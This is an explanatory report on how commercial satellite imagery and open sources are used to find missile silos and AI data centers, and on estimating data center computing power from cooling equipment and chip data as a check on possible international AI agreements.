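# Commercial satellite images and open sources as a check on AI agreements

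## How independent analysts watch missile and nuclear sites from space

Private companies sell satellite images of the Earth's surface, and since about 2000 the best of these have been sharp enough for people outside government to find and study weapons facilities. Analysts at universities, research institutes and newsrooms read the images alongside permits, company statements, news reports, photographs and anything else the public can lawfully obtain, a practice known as open-source intelligence (OSINT). Researchers now use similar methods to track the data centers that train and run artificial intelligence, and some propose using them to check an international limit on AI computing power, though no such limit is in force. Much of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from their use on missile silos and nuclear plants.

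### What a commercial image shows

Most of the images in this field are electro-optical, meaning that the satellite records reflected sunlight to produce an image like a photograph. These images show only the outside of buildings. Their usefulness to an analyst depends largely on resolution and revisit rate. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller figure means more detail. Revisit rate is how often a satellite, or a group of satellites, photographs the same place.

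Buyers usually have to trade detail against coverage, because a satellite that sees fine detail photographs only a small area at a time. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) gives the footprint of a high-resolution image as about 30 square miles. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, uses a fleet of small Dove satellites to photograph most of the world's land about once a day, at a resolution of roughly 3 meters. One pixel at that resolution covers as much ground as a hundred pixels at 30 centimeters, so a warehouse has a clear shape but a truck is a blur. Analysts therefore tend to search with the coarse, frequent images and order sharp ones for the few places they want to examine more closely.

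Governments could watch these sites from space long before anyone else could. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, traces this ability to the American CORONA satellites of the 1960s, whose resolution improved from 12 meters to 1.5 meters by the time the program ended in 1972. Such satellites became the main American tool for checking arms control treaties. Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which let it check a treaty without entering the other party's territory. The public got its first satellite images in 1972, but their 80-meter resolution was too coarse to be of much use for this purpose. In early 2000, only one commercial satellite had a resolution better than 2 meters. By 2015, nearly thirty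 did, and the sharpest reached 31 centimeters.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not using their civilian programs for weapons work, set up an imagery unit in 2001. According to Pabian, the agency uses purchased images to plan inspections and to compare a site with what the state has declared. Images also improve its chances of finding something undeclared. However, the agency reportedly may not search a whole country systematically for hidden sites and needs other information that points to a location first, while independent analysts can search anywhere.

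Analysts still have to work out what an image shows. Pabian's account centers on signatures, the visible features that, alone or in combination, identify a site as one kind of facility and not another. A good signature comes from something the facility needs. Coal and nuclear power plants both have generator halls, cooling systems and a switchyard, but only the coal plant has black piles of fuel and long conveyors leading to a furnace.

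Governments have tried to hide the signs that analysts look for. Iraq buried about the last 1.5 kilometers of the power lines to its uranium enrichment site at Tarmiya. Iran enclosed the electrical substation at its Natanz enrichment plant in what looked like an ordinary workshop. Syria built a reactor mostly below ground level and put a false façade on the visible part to make it resemble the old fortresses along that stretch of the Euphrates. Pabian judges that such efforts rarely succeed completely, but successes are hard to count because outsiders don't know about the sites that stayed hidden.

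### The silo fields near Yumen and Hami

China trains its missile crews near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, and in 2019 it started digging silos there, the vertical shafts from which intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* uses satellite images to trace how one of them was built. Workers prepared the ground in July. By early August, images showed a deep hole 6 meters wide inside a shallower pit of 14 to 15 meters. A month later, a shelter stood over it. In early 2021, builders put up inflatable domes, much like those over indoor tennis courts, at ten more spots in the same area.

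The shelters keep sand and frost off the concrete, and they also hide the work from satellites. But analysts had seen the ground before some of the shelters went up, and had seen silo components lying outside them, so they came to recognize this kind of shelter as a sign of silo construction. The shelter was also far easier to find than the silo. The common type of dome covers about 4,125 square meters, or some 460 pixels in an image with 3-meter pixels, while the 6-meter hole beneath it would be two pixels across.

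Jeffrey Lewis was then directing the East Asia program at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) in Monterey, California, and Decker Eveleth was a former fellow there. They had already worked together on a catalog of the units in China's missile force. They spent weeks going through Planet's images of northwestern China. In the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province, Eveleth found the domes again, about 120 of them spread over some 700 square miles, each about 3 kilometers from its nearest neighbor. Other features were also consistent with missile silos. At some sites the round excavation was visible before the dome covered it, and trenches, presumably for communications cables, connected each possible launch control center to ten silos.

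Lewis and Eveleth say the find would have been impossible without frequent images of a wide area. The size of the field supports their claim. A high-resolution image covers 30 square miles, so covering the Yumen field once would take more than twenty, even if the buyer already knew where to point the satellite. Analysts can also miss construction that archived images show. Work near Yumen began in March 2020, some fifteen months before the announcement. Most of the building came after February 2021, and Lewis and Eveleth at first told people that work had started then. They corrected themselves after re-examining older images and finding construction they had missed.

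The Washington Post (2021) broke the story on June 30, with a count of 119 silos. The year before, the US Defense Department had estimated that China had about 100 ICBMs in total. Within a month, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a research organization in Washington, found a second field near Hami, in eastern Xinjiang. In *China’s Nuclear Missile Silos, Flash Floods in the Himalayas*, a post for Planet, Kimball (2021) reports that Dove images also made this find possible and that the two fields together had roughly 230 silos. By late 2021 analysts also knew of a third field, near Ordos, and the federation counted about 300 silos in all.

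After the Hami report, US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear arsenal, "all but confirmed" the finding on Twitter, in the words of Good Authority, a political science publication. The command had probably known for a long time. Good Authority suggests two reasons for its silence: speaking first might have exposed what American spy satellites can do, and it might have created domestic pressure for a harder line on Beijing. Much of what independent analysts add to national technical means is evidence that others can check. A government may see more but be unable or unwilling to show it, whereas anyone can buy the image that Lewis and Eveleth used and dispute their reading of it. China's government had neither confirmed nor denied the silos when the federation published its follow-up later in 2021.

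By then builders had removed more than 40 shelters, at least 29 of them at Yumen, and the images showed what appeared to be silo hatches on raised mounds, with access roads wide enough for missile trucks to turn. The evidence that these were silos was now very strong, but there was still no strong evidence of what they would hold. Lewis leaned strongly toward the view that China was building more silos than missiles so that an attacker could not know which ones to hit, while Eveleth was neutral. China had dug decoy silos before, and in the late 1970s the United States planned 4,600 shelters for 200 MX missiles, or 23 for each. At that ratio the 120 silos near Yumen would hold about five missiles; with one in each, they would more than double the arsenal. Images of closed hatches were consistent with either number, and the Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2021 that no outsider knew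 how many of the silos China would eventually arm. A treaty that limits missiles depends on that number. Data centers pose a similar problem, because images of the buildings do not show the chips inside.

Lewis has since left Monterey. *Jeffrey Lewis*, a profile from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), lists Lewis as a Senior Research Scholar and William J. Perry Lecturer at Stanford and a member of the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude. From 2022 to 2025 Lewis sat on the US Secretary of State's International Security Advisory Board.

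### Textile mills, hotels and other mistakes

The construction at Yumen could have been something other than missile silos. The Federation of American Scientists found at least one other place in China with a similar but much tighter grid of construction sites, and sharper images showed that it was a wind farm being built. In this case the check was easy and came before publication. In other cases it came late, or from people who had never looked at a satellite image.

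Pabian describes a cotton spinning mill in northeastern Syria that was suspected of being a secret centrifuge facility, where fast-spinning machines would enrich uranium. The suspicion began with an allegation that the site was under international scrutiny, and overhead images of a large industrial building did little to dispel it. Information from the ground cleared the mill. A German journalist, Paul-Anton Krüger, interviewed the chief engineer who had built it, volunteers found photographs on sharing sites, and the analyst Tamara Patton made a 3D model. Pabian still thinks the first inquiry was justified, given what the allegation implied, but it would have been a mistake to stop there.

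The second case is a hotel outside Shiraz, Iran. Early in construction, it was a deep round excavation with a circular concrete base, and it looked much like the Arak reactor at the same stage. Iran had also told the IAEA that it planned a research reactor at Shiraz, so an analyst would have had reason to expect one there. Pabian presents the hotel as a look-alike that could fool someone, but names nobody who mistook it for a reactor. Ground photographs, map labels, the builders' websites or older images showing an amusement park on the site in 2005 would have settled the question quickly. Waiting would eventually have settled it too, because the building became a thirty-story tower beside a shopping mall.

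A round foundation is weak evidence of a reactor because hotels, water tanks and many other structures have one too, and an early building site shows little else. At Yumen the analysts had a known example of the same shelter, pictures of the ground before it was covered, and a pattern that repeated over a hundred times. In the hotel case there was only one ambiguous shape and a reason to be suspicious. Local knowledge also helps. In 2013 a former CIA analyst's "mystery complex" in western China briefly excited the press, until the blogger Stefan Geens, who knew the area, explained that it was a new industrial park.

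Open sources can also help refute a deliberate false accusation against a site. In 2015 an Iranian opposition group announced that it had located an underground enrichment plant in Tehran. According to Pabian, Lewis searched OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit, and found the GPS track of a European technician who had visited the building. Lewis wrote to the technician and made a strong case that the building was used to process security badges. A blogger then showed that the group's photograph of the underground facility was cropped from a picture in a company brochure. Satellite images provided supporting evidence that construction had begun too early to fit the group's story. In an arms agreement, this kind of work would protect a party from a false alarm, in which a site flagged as a suspected violation turns out to be something else.

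Pabian recommends that analysts state their confidence in every identification, from "suspect" through "possible" to "probable", because readers take an unqualified label as certain. The Federation of American Scientists did this with the Chinese silos, calling them "suspected" or "apparent" even as its confidence grew.

### The 2026 hold on Middle East images

All of this depends on someone being willing to sell the images. For several months in 2026, the most important seller would not sell images of a large region.

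The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. In the first days of the war, news organizations used commercial images to show damage at American bases and to examine a missile strike that killed about 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. On March 6, Planet announced a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Planet extended the delay to fourteen days on March 11 and added all of Iran. The company said it wanted to keep adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported that Planet and its competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, both said at the time that no government had ordered the limits.

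On April 4 Planet made the hold indefinite and extended it back to images from March 9. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes Planet's email to customers, which this time named the source of the request and said the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold pictures of the region. Planet would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing controls.

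Under US law, every American satellite operator needs a license that lets the government order it to withhold images on national security grounds, a power known as shutter control. Columbia Journalism Review notes that the government has never formally used this power, and that since 2020 the rules have required any restriction to cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary. A voluntary request got the same result without a formal order, probably for commercial reasons. In the New York Times opinion video *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), open-source researcher Ollie Ballinger points out that the American government is these companies' biggest customer.

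Sam Lair, a research associate at CNS, accepted part of the official reasoning. Lair told Columbia Journalism Review that nobody wants an enemy choosing targets from commercial images, but that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem." Older images are little help in hitting a moving target, but they are still very useful to an analyst checking whether a bombed nuclear plant is under repair. The indefinite hold blocked access to those images too. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) lists monitoring of Iran's nuclear program among the work that the restrictions had hindered, according to the New York Times video.

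The hold on Iran lasted until early July. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on July 5 that access had been restored. A day earlier, InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026), relaying the BBC, said nearly 800 Iranian locations were visible again, including nuclear sites, ammunition depots and missile bases. Within days, journalists were interpreting the released images as signs that Iran had begun to restore its nuclear work, according to РБК-Україна's *Іран почав відновлювати "ядерку" згідно із супутниковими знимками*. If they were right, Planet's customers missed the start of that work. In November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) still described Planet's access to the Middle East as only partly restored, and said the limits had extended to Gaza and southern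 Lebanon.

Other suppliers filled some of the gap. Investigators bought sharp images from Airbus in France, at a few hundred dollars each, and from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. They also used coarser images from Copernicus, the European Union's public satellite program. Another source was Iran's state-affiliated media, which published satellite images of the damage they said Iranian strikes had done to American bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post located 128 of these images and checked 109 of them against Copernicus. The newspaper documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told Columbia Journalism Review that with recent Planet images they could have been more precise and fully confident that the Iranian images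 were genuine.

So a determined newsroom could still establish what had happened at a known location, but finding an unknown one would be harder. Columbia Journalism Review calls Planet's daily coverage unparalleled among commercial satellites, and a find like the one at Yumen depended on that coverage. Buying single images from Airbus would help only someone who already knew where to look.

When American firms stopped selling images of certain places, Chinese companies quickly offered their own, according to Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce cited by Militarnyi. He worries that adversaries keep their access while journalists and aid groups lose theirs. For treaty monitoring, a second seller under a different government is a useful but imperfect safeguard, since neither Washington nor Beijing could then close the market alone. In May the United States imposed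 sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images to Iran. An analyst who buys from a company that answers to one party to an agreement also has to consider what the company may have left out. Pressure on American sellers may grow too, as the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

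## Finding an AI data center and confirming what it is

Analysts searching for an AI data center usually start with a news story, permit or company statement that names a town or county, then look for the building there. Lewis and Eveleth, by contrast, found the Yumen silos by scanning a desert for a kind of shelter they already knew. The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers, and its *Methodology* explains how it finds them. It counts several buildings as one data center if they run chips specialized for AI, share an operator or hardware owner, and stand near each other, usually within 10 kilometers.

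### From a news report to a building

Leads come from company announcements, the press, other databases, social media posts and Epoch AI's earlier work on clusters of AI chips. Some finds are accidental. While looking for part of Prometheus, Meta's data center in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft in the same business park.

If a lead gives only a rough location, analysts search the area by eye in free images. Google Earth has sharp images, but they may be old. Copernicus's Sentinel-2 satellites provide new images every five days at a resolution of 10 meters, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's training webinar *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026). At that resolution, a building of 100,000 square meters fills about a thousand pixels, while a backup generator is smaller than one. Analysts can therefore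 spot cleared land and large new buildings, but can't easily tell what the buildings are. Clearing is often easy to see because many American data centers replace vegetation. CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says* cites a Washington Post analysis that found hundreds of them being built on farmland, shrubland and forest.

The next step, as with missile sites, is to buy detailed images of the most promising places. These cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to Christina Krawec, an imagery analyst formerly at the IAEA and the US Department of Defense, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026). Even at $15, one set of images covering a 1,000-square-kilometer county would cost $15,000.

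Epoch AI first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times, then read that some were in Madison County. In Google Earth, its analysts noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land in the county, zoomed in, and saw buildings that could be data centers. The buildings matched those in a detailed image of an Amazon data center that the analysts had already identified in Indiana, so Epoch AI considered the find confirmed.

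The match was good evidence largely because press reports had already identified the owner and the county, so the analysts only had to decide which buildings in that county were Amazon's data centers. A resemblance to one building in Indiana would have been much weaker evidence if they had been searching the whole United States. The comparison also depends on a company reusing its designs, so it would not help identify a company's first data center.

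When a visual search fails, Epoch AI uses AI tools to look for an exact address in permits and other documents. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. But local governments differ in what they put online, and rules vary even more between countries.

### Cooling units, generators and a substation

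Data centers and warehouses are both big buildings with flat, often white roofs, and Amazon owns many of each. Krawec suggests looking at what surrounds the building. If there are only trucks and loading areas, it is probably a warehouse. A data center should have cooling and power equipment beside it. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the main hall. Generators keep the chips running if the main power supply fails, and a substation connects the site to the grid. Epoch AI uses the combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation to tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

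| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Rectangular clusters of units with large round fans | 50 cm or finer |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with grids of small fans, on the roof or beside the hall | About 30 cm or finer to see the fans |
| Backup generators | Narrow boxes without fans, evenly spaced in rows near the hall | 50 cm or finer |
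| Substation | Gray lot with transformers, steel frames and cables, or a plain building | 50 cm or finer |

These descriptions, from Krawec and Epoch AI, fit American sites best. In China, builders often put a rectangular cover over the substation, though cables still come out of it. Substations in the United Arab Emirates may also be indoors, which Krawec attributes to the heat. An analyst who expects an open gray lot could overlook the substation or mistake it for a storage building. Designs also vary by company, and Amazon's standard one has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI one such data center can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. An analyst has to rely more on the shape of the building, the generators and the substation to recognize one.

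Equipment next to a hall may also have nothing to do with it. A substation may serve the whole neighborhood, and a data center's own power plant may be many kilometers away.

Even a clear set of features does not show that a data center runs AI. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, and warn that they may struggle to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Bitcoin mines are easy to confuse with AI data centers. A thermal image that SatVu (2025) released of a mine in Rockdale, Texas, also shows cooling systems and substations. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW, according to a government count that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite in *How to Catch a GPU*. To confirm that a site is for AI, analysts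 generally need to know who owns it, when it was built and what chips the owner has bought, and most of that information comes from documents.

### Dating construction at Ajman

Construction is easier to follow than operation, because so much changes on the ground. Krawec divides it into eight stages:

1. site clearing
2. data hall planning
3. foundation work
4. steel framing
5. roofing
6. cladding
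7. installation of cooling and electrical equipment
8. commissioning, when the operator tests the equipment and puts it into service

Each image only sets a limit on when a construction stage happened. If one picture shows a bare foundation and the next a finished roof, the framing went up between the two dates. Pictures from before the roof goes on are especially useful because the foundations may show how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold. Commissioning is the hardest stage to put a date on because little changes outside by then, and cars in the parking lot show only that staff are probably there. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to determine whether a data center is running.

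Krawec tested the stages on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, using free images from Google Earth and Copernicus. The builder, Khazna Data Centers, is the biggest in the region. It planned 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total. On October 15, 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth, so the announcement was accurate, though work had begun earlier. By May 2024 there were already storage units and two fenced construction yards, but an analyst could not have known from them that a data center was coming.

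On April 21, 2025, a Khazna press release said that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, with large stretches of bare ground to the east. This casts doubt on the claim, although the image was taken 18 days before the press release. Later images are stronger evidence against it. On August 22, four months after the announcement, the steel frame was only nearing completion, and the easternmost part of the building was still exposed foundation. Krawec acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something other than the frame, perhaps parts not yet visible at the site. If the company meant the frame, it announced completion at least four months early.

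The schedule also changed. In October 2024 Khazna said the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months. The April press release gave December 2026 as the completion date for an "initial project phase", 26 months after the first announcement. Krawec gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning, which makes the new date realistic and suggests the original was too early from the start. Images from November 2025, after the original start date had passed, show the roof still under construction.

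Ajman was a favorable case, with an announced project, a known location and plenty of free images. It shows how well an analyst can check a company's account of a known site, but not how many sites remain undiscovered.

### How much of the world's AI computing Epoch AI has located

Epoch AI measures the coverage of its data center database in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. It adds up its capacity estimates for each site and compares the total with its estimate of the capacity of all AI chips sold. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that when the database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American data centers with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, around 15% of the roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. By August 2026 the database had grown to 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia,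 according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

The interval is wide, and both sides of the comparison are estimates. But even the interval's low end is about double the 2025 figure, so coverage has clearly improved.

Most of the remaining 54% could be missing because of how Epoch AI chooses what to include, rather than because the sites are hidden. The headline of 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* suggests secrecy, but Epoch AI learns of many sites from the companies that own them. The group gives priority to the biggest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out any that began operating before 2024. Chips in an older building can therefore count toward the world total but not the database's, even when the building's location is public. Data centers below 100 MW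 attract less attention, but there are many of them, and together they could hold a significant share of the world's AI chips. Most sites in the database are also still American.

Other public data supports this explanation. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, by Richardson and colleagues, presents a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States, assembled from public information. Not all of these are AI data centers, but the number suggests how many documented projects a list of 75 can leave out. Koopmanschap and Barten report that when Epoch AI's database covered the locations of only 15% of AI chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. The owner was therefore known for most of the chips whose location was missing. Some of the rest could still be in secret facilities, but the coverage figure cannot show whether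 they are, however low or high it is.

### Searching without a lead

Finding a site that no document mentions is much harder. Krawec doubts that analysts can do it from images alone, even for hyperscale data centers (in the report, those of at least 50 to 100 MW), because the buildings may be too generic. Software could in principle scan far more images than people can, but Krawec calls automated detection "primarily conceptual" for now. It would need a large set of training images and a way to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

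In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies buildings as data centers or not. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in Clymer's test and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. A 10 MW data center holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so this test suggests that software could recognize sites well below Krawec's hyperscale range. Koopmanschap and Barten base their own detection limit on this single test. They do not report how often the program mistook something else for a data center, which matters as much as the detection rate when searching a whole country.

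When hidden data centers are rare, even an accurate detection program can flag mostly ordinary buildings. In an imagined country with 10,000 large buildings, 10 are hidden data centers. A program detects 90% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings, so it finds 9 of the 10 data centers but also flags about 100 ordinary buildings. Only about one flag in twelve is correct, even though the program classifies about 99% of the buildings correctly.

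A hundred false alarms would still be manageable, since analysts could buy a sharp image of each flagged building. Suppose this second check, again with invented numbers, keeps 90% of the real sites and 5% of the false ones. About 8 data centers and 5 other buildings would remain, few enough to investigate one by one. But if the program has to scan a million buildings, a 1% error rate produces about 10,000 false alarms, and the second check still leaves 500.

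A false alarm rate of 1% may not be achievable. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a 10 MW data center stands out because it needs large cooling equipment but can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower is a useful clue, but a program that flagged every building with one would have a false alarm rate of about 3%. To do better, it would have to distinguish the tall arrays on the ground at a data center from the smaller units on other buildings' roofs. Cooling towers don't help identify smaller data centers. At 1 MW, these typically use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and at 0.1 MW the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container.

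A second source of evidence would help most if it didn't lead to the same errors as the first. Koopmanschap and Barten propose using electricity records, because data centers draw a high and nearly constant load. However, a cold-storage warehouse also has large cooling units and a steady load, so it could be mistaken for a data center on both kinds of evidence. The utility would also have to cooperate, and a data center with its own power plant might not appear in the utility's records.

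Programs of this kind already map other structures over large areas. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) presents a world map of commercial solar installations and onshore wind turbines, and *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale* (Nazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods of finding brick kilns on more than 1.3 million image tiles from South and Central Asia. Solar farms and wind turbines are easier to detect than data centers because the panels and towers are in the open and volunteers have already marked many of them on OpenStreetMap. *Global Renewables Watch* still needed a separate model to remove false positives. Programs also have far fewer examples of large data centers to learn from. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide above 10 MW, which was probably an undercount. The task is easier for commercial software that works on known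 sites, as in the construction monitoring that Vantor (2026) sells.

All these detection rates apply only if nobody is trying to hide a data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than putting it underground or underwater, because deliveries and staff would attract little notice. A program trained on undisguised data centers might never flag such a building. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues expect images and open sources to be most useful for finding hidden sites when inspectors can visit the suspicious ones.

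## Estimating a data center's computing power from images

Once analysts know that a building is an AI data center, they can estimate how much computing power it could hold. They can't see the chips, so they start with the cooling equipment outside. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the operator has to install enough equipment to remove it. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media that the group first tries to estimate a site's electrical power, often from its cooling, and then uses that to work out its computing power and cost.

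### From cooling fans to megawatts

Epoch AI begins by using the fans to tell air-cooled chillers from cooling towers. At Stargate Abilene, a data center in Texas that OpenAI uses, a sharp image shows rectangular units with 24 fans each, so Epoch AI identified them as air-cooled chillers. Analysts then count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans or the unit itself. Epoch AI compared these features with the rated capacity of hundreds of cooling products and found a strong relationship, which it uses to estimate how much heat one unit can remove. Two formulas turn that into power:

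IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead is a number slightly above one, because the cooling also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally the ratio of a whole site's average energy use to that of its computing equipment. Peak PUE uses maximum power instead. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has evidence of a different value. A Google site with 100 MW of IT power would need about 120 MW in total.

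Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a test of the cooling estimate. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute equal one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

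144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. The conversion assumes the water cools by about 5.6°C in the tower, so the permit confirms the equipment's rating, not the heat it removes on a given day.

The permit does not confirm the IT power either. Cooling capacity should fall between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling implies roughly 175 to 210 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW per building. Spare cooling capacity might explain some of the gap, but neither that page nor the published method addresses it. If the IT power were 175 MW, the building could hold more than twice as much computing as Epoch AI estimates.

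### How large the errors are

Product specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Analysts can count the fans in an image but can't tell how fast they turn, as Krawec notes in the report for the Federation of American Scientists.

Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the reference data, so the model may be less accurate at a new site. A separate analysis suggests that 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate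 of 100 MW, that range is about 71 to 140 MW.

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model and got 1.5 GW. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The mistake was easy to notice because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but the same mistake at a site with less equipment could produce a wrong figure that looked reasonable.

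Analysts can reduce this risk by comparing the cooling estimate with other evidence. Air quality permits usually list the number and capacity of the backup generators, which are often enough to run the whole site at full power. But a permit describes a plan that may change, and the largest AI data centers increasingly have less backup power than they need at their peak. Epoch AI had six estimates for Abilene, some from direct reports of the power capacity and others from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The highest is 37% above the lowest, which is good agreement for such different methods, although some of the reports may rely on the same company plans.

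Power capacity was harder to estimate from cooling equipment at Colossus, the data center Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. According to Krawec, Epoch AI's calculations gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. Krawec got a closer estimate from the substations. The local utility had labeled one of them as 150 MW on a satellite image, and another looked about the same size, so Krawec inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's own figures agree: 142 MW from the first, 150 MW from the second and 8 MW from a small older substation. But the utility had published these figures before Krawec wrote the report, so the estimate was not a blind test.

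### From megawatts to chips

When Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips at a site, it can calculate computing power directly. It usually doesn't, so it infers the chip type from the owner and the date. Its records estimate which chips each company has bought over time, and it assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For a Google data center that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, TPU v6e and TPU v7. For a Microsoft data center operating by the second quarter of 2025, it would assume Nvidia's B200. Three more formulas complete the estimate:

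Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Performance = chip quantity × operations per second per chip

H100-equivalents = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Chip power is the rated power of a single AI chip. The server overhead accounts for the processors, memory and networking in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI combines the two overheads into one factor of 1.74. The number in the last formula is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, in operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed because it believes most training runs for the most advanced models use that format.

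Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power, and each of its chips draws 1,000 watts and performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about twice as many as an H100. With the combined overhead, each chip needs 1,740 watts, so the site can power about 57,500 chips. Together they have the computing power of about 116,000 H100s.

Misreading a data sheet or product name can double the estimate. Nvidia usually advertises a speed that assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some calculations. This is twice the speed that applies to most work, so Epoch AI halves it. Each Nvidia GB200 contains two B200 chips, so a news report of "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, it usually means 50,000.

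### The same power, ten times the computing

New chips do more computing per watt than old ones, so analysts can't reliably estimate a site's computing power from its electrical power unless they know how old its chips are. Epoch AI estimates that the Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or about 840 per megawatt. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. A 100 MW site would hold 84,000 H100-equivalents at the current ratio and 229,000 at the projected one.

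These averages combine old and new buildings. The difference is larger if each increase in Epoch AI's timeline is assigned to the building that opened at that point:

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,410 |
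| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,080 |

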